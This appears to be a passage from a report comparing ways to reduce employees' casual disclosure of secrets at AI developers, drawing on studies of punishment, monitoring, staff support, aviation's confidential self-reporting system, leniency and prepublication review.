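In these experiments the company always knew who had failed, because it had sent the emails itself. An employer rarely hears about a remark made to a friend, so an employee may think even a severe penalty is unlikely. Publicised dismissals like Meta's can make the threat more vivid, but they do not help the company detect disclosures.

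Harsh treatment can also make a developer less likely to find out about disclosures. According to CREST Research's *Phishing your staff*, fear of punishment can breed resentment and stop people from reporting incidents. Enforced training and punishment harmed employees' wellbeing, while brief training changed behaviour without that harm.

Monitoring is the usual way to make discovery more likely, but its record is unimpressive. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found no relationship between monitoring and performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction, slightly more stress and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, a category that covers misconduct from slacking to theft.

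The last correlation was only 0.09, so monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. Some employers may also have introduced monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving. An experiment can rule that out, and *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes one with 200 US employees. People who knew that software was watching them cheated more on a set of tasks than people who didn't expect surveillance. The researchers suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because someone else has taken charge of it.

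If that is right, an engineer who thinks of security as the monitoring team's job may be less careful about sharing secrets in conversation, which software can't monitor. However, these studies didn't measure leaks, and cheating on a task for an experimenter is very different from describing an unreleased model. Mellor also cites a study in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%, so a company that needs to log access to model weights should tell staff what it records and why.

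### Support for staff

The Software Engineering Institute has studied whether treating employees well reduces insider incidents. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. They rated each insider's engagement with the job, relationships with colleagues and sense of being supported by the organisation. Only the rating for support was negative in all three cases.

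Moore and colleagues then asked people who run insider-threat programmes to estimate how well supported staff at their organisation felt and how often insiders misbehaved. Organisations with higher estimates of support had lower estimates of misbehaviour. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), the survey had only 23 usable responses from a group of about 90 organisations. Only about five respondents answered every question. The same person also supplied both estimates, so someone with a low opinion of their employer might have marked it down on both. Moore and colleagues say their result does not generalise to other organisations.

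In a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 staff, the number of insider incidents over 20 years fell from six to three when employees became dissatisfied half as fast and recovered their satisfaction 50% faster. This result follows from assumptions about how many dissatisfied people turn to attack, and does not show that those assumptions are correct.

The theory behind positive deterrence fits casual disclosure badly. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on this work, explains that support reduces intentional threats by reducing disgruntlement. The engineer at the party had no grievance. She was proud of her work, and an employer who made her prouder might lead her to talk about it more. Support could still help indirectly, because people who expect fair treatment are probably more willing to admit a mistake.

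In the one trial of small rewards covered here, Lain and colleagues promised some of the Swiss employees a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, and the promise made no observable difference. Rewards that confer status might work better. For example, internal prizes or talks to cleared colleagues could safely give researchers some of the credit they miss because their work is secret.

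### Admitting a slip without punishment

Aviation has half a century of experience with asking people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

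The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by paying NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what a person who reports gets in return. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

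- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

NASA's analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter, send the reporter a dated slip as proof of the report, and destroy the original report. They also warn whoever can fix the problem. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread.

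The system received about 400 reports a month at first and nearly 9,000 in February 2026. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts. The reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off, landing and other critical stages of a flight. People clearly use the system, but NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. ACSF (2026), which reviewed a reporting programme for business aviation, reached a similar conclusion. Reports are fuller when they carry no risk of punishment, and they show where danger is concentrated but not yet how much it has changed.

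Early reports would help an AI developer most when it can still act on the leak. It can change an exposed password before anyone uses it, or drop a leaked question from an evaluation. If someone reveals an embargoed flaw, a prompt report lets the people preparing the fix release it sooner. PHP's maintainers brought a release forward in this way, but only after strangers were already discussing the flaws in public. A leaked training method is harder to contain. The company can ask the listener to keep quiet, but it has to act quickly. In the Kronos case, the analyst's friend passed on the merger tip the same day.

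In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the extra work was acceptable, and that staff kept reporting over long periods. These employees were mostly reporting other people's emails, though, and it is much easier to forward a suspicious message than to confess to an indiscretion.

Aviation's rules would also need changes. A company can't destroy the details of a report as NASA does, because it needs to know what the person said and to whom in order to contain a leak. It can still keep the reporter's name within a small team that has no say over discipline, as NASA has none over pilots' licences. The word "inadvertent" would need clarifying too. It plainly covers a wrong setting or a misdirected email, but it may not cover the engineer at the party, who meant to speak but not to do harm. An employer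 who wants her to report the disclosure would have to say in advance that such cases count.

### Whether leniency weakens deterrence

People might talk more freely if they can confess afterwards and keep their jobs. The experiments on punishment give this concern some support, since employees who had faced a consequence did better on the next test.

Forgiving people who come forward leaves the penalty in place for everyone who does not. Suppose a company would detect 2 in 100 casual disclosures on its own. An engineer who stays silent faces the same 2% chance of dismissal whether or not her colleagues can confess safely. Leniency gives her a reason to report, and the company gives up only the chance to punish people it would mostly never have caught. Teixeira's supervisors stayed silent, which shows what an organisation loses when reporting seems too dangerous.

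The remaining risk of waiving penalties for people who confess is that someone may keep disclosing secrets because they expect to be excused. Aviation limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and by denying a second waiver for five years to anyone found in violation. Teixeira would not have qualified under similar terms because he deliberately posted secrets for more than a year.

Evidence from competition law suggests that leniency can even strengthen deterrence. In 1993 the US government made it easier for a company to escape prosecution by being the first to confess to a price-fixing cartel. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of cases and found a pattern consistent with the new policy exposing more cartels and discouraging companies from forming them. The comparison is imperfect because each member of a cartel fears that another will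 confess first, while an engineer who tells a friend about a training method has less reason to fear that the friend will report it.

### Review before publication

Some governments and companies require staff to submit writing for approval before publishing it. The CIA asks its officers to agree to this for life. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made a former officer, Frank Snepp, give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

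Prepublication review can be slow and open to abuse. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, submitted a memoir at the end of December 2019. In late April 2020 the official reviewing it told him she saw no remaining classified information, but the White House started a second review, and in June he published without final approval. A judge thought he had probably disclosed secrets but refused to block the book, because copies were already in shops and newsrooms around the world. The official later alleged that political appointees had interfered with her work. A reviewer at an AI developer could face similar pressure over a paper that embarrasses the company, so a safety researcher needs someone independent to appeal to.

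Companies often delay publication deliberately. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. Still, researchers are probably less tempted to hint at their work during a six-month wait than under a permanent ban.

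The effect of review on leaks is much harder to establish than the delay it causes. Reviewers surely remove secrets from drafts, but the public never sees what they remove, and an organisation that reviews everything has no unreviewed staff to compare against.

Withholding papers can reveal the subject of secret research. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on uranium fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from American journals and wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret bomb project. Competitors could similarly learn a team's subject, but not its method, if the team had published every few months and then suddenly stopped.

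### The measures compared

No study in the table counted work secrets that staff told outsiders in conversation, so the third column is a judgement about which motives each measure could plausibly affect.

| Measure | Best evidence | Motive addressed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security training | Randomised trial with 19,789 hospital staff: 1.7 points fewer phishing clicks | Carelessness; a wish to help that a stranger exploits | Staff time, false confidence |
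| Reminders with a mild consequence | Trial with 4,554 Swiss employees: at least as good as training | Carelessness | Fatigue, some fear of managers |
| Prompts before sending or posting | Six-week trial with 28 Facebook users: fewer unintended disclosures | Carelessness; argument, on systems the company controls | Annoyance, warnings that people learn to ignore |
| Punishment | Field experiment on phishing: punished staff did not fail again | Status and argument, if the company is likely to find out | Fewer people admit mistakes |
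| Monitoring | 70 samples of workers: no better performance, slightly more misconduct | Careless handling of files | Stress, resentment, false accusations |
| Support for staff | Survey of 23 organisations: less misbehaviour where staff feel supported | Mainly grudges; perhaps status, through internal recognition | Managers' time |
| Self-reporting without punishment | Aviation: 2.3 million reports, unknown number of accidents prevented | Carelessness; a wish to help; status and argument only if the rules cover deliberate remarks | Occasional undeserved leniency |
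| Review before publication | Individual cases, with no comparison of leak rates | A wish to help; status sought through papers and posts | Delay, lost credit, possible censorship |
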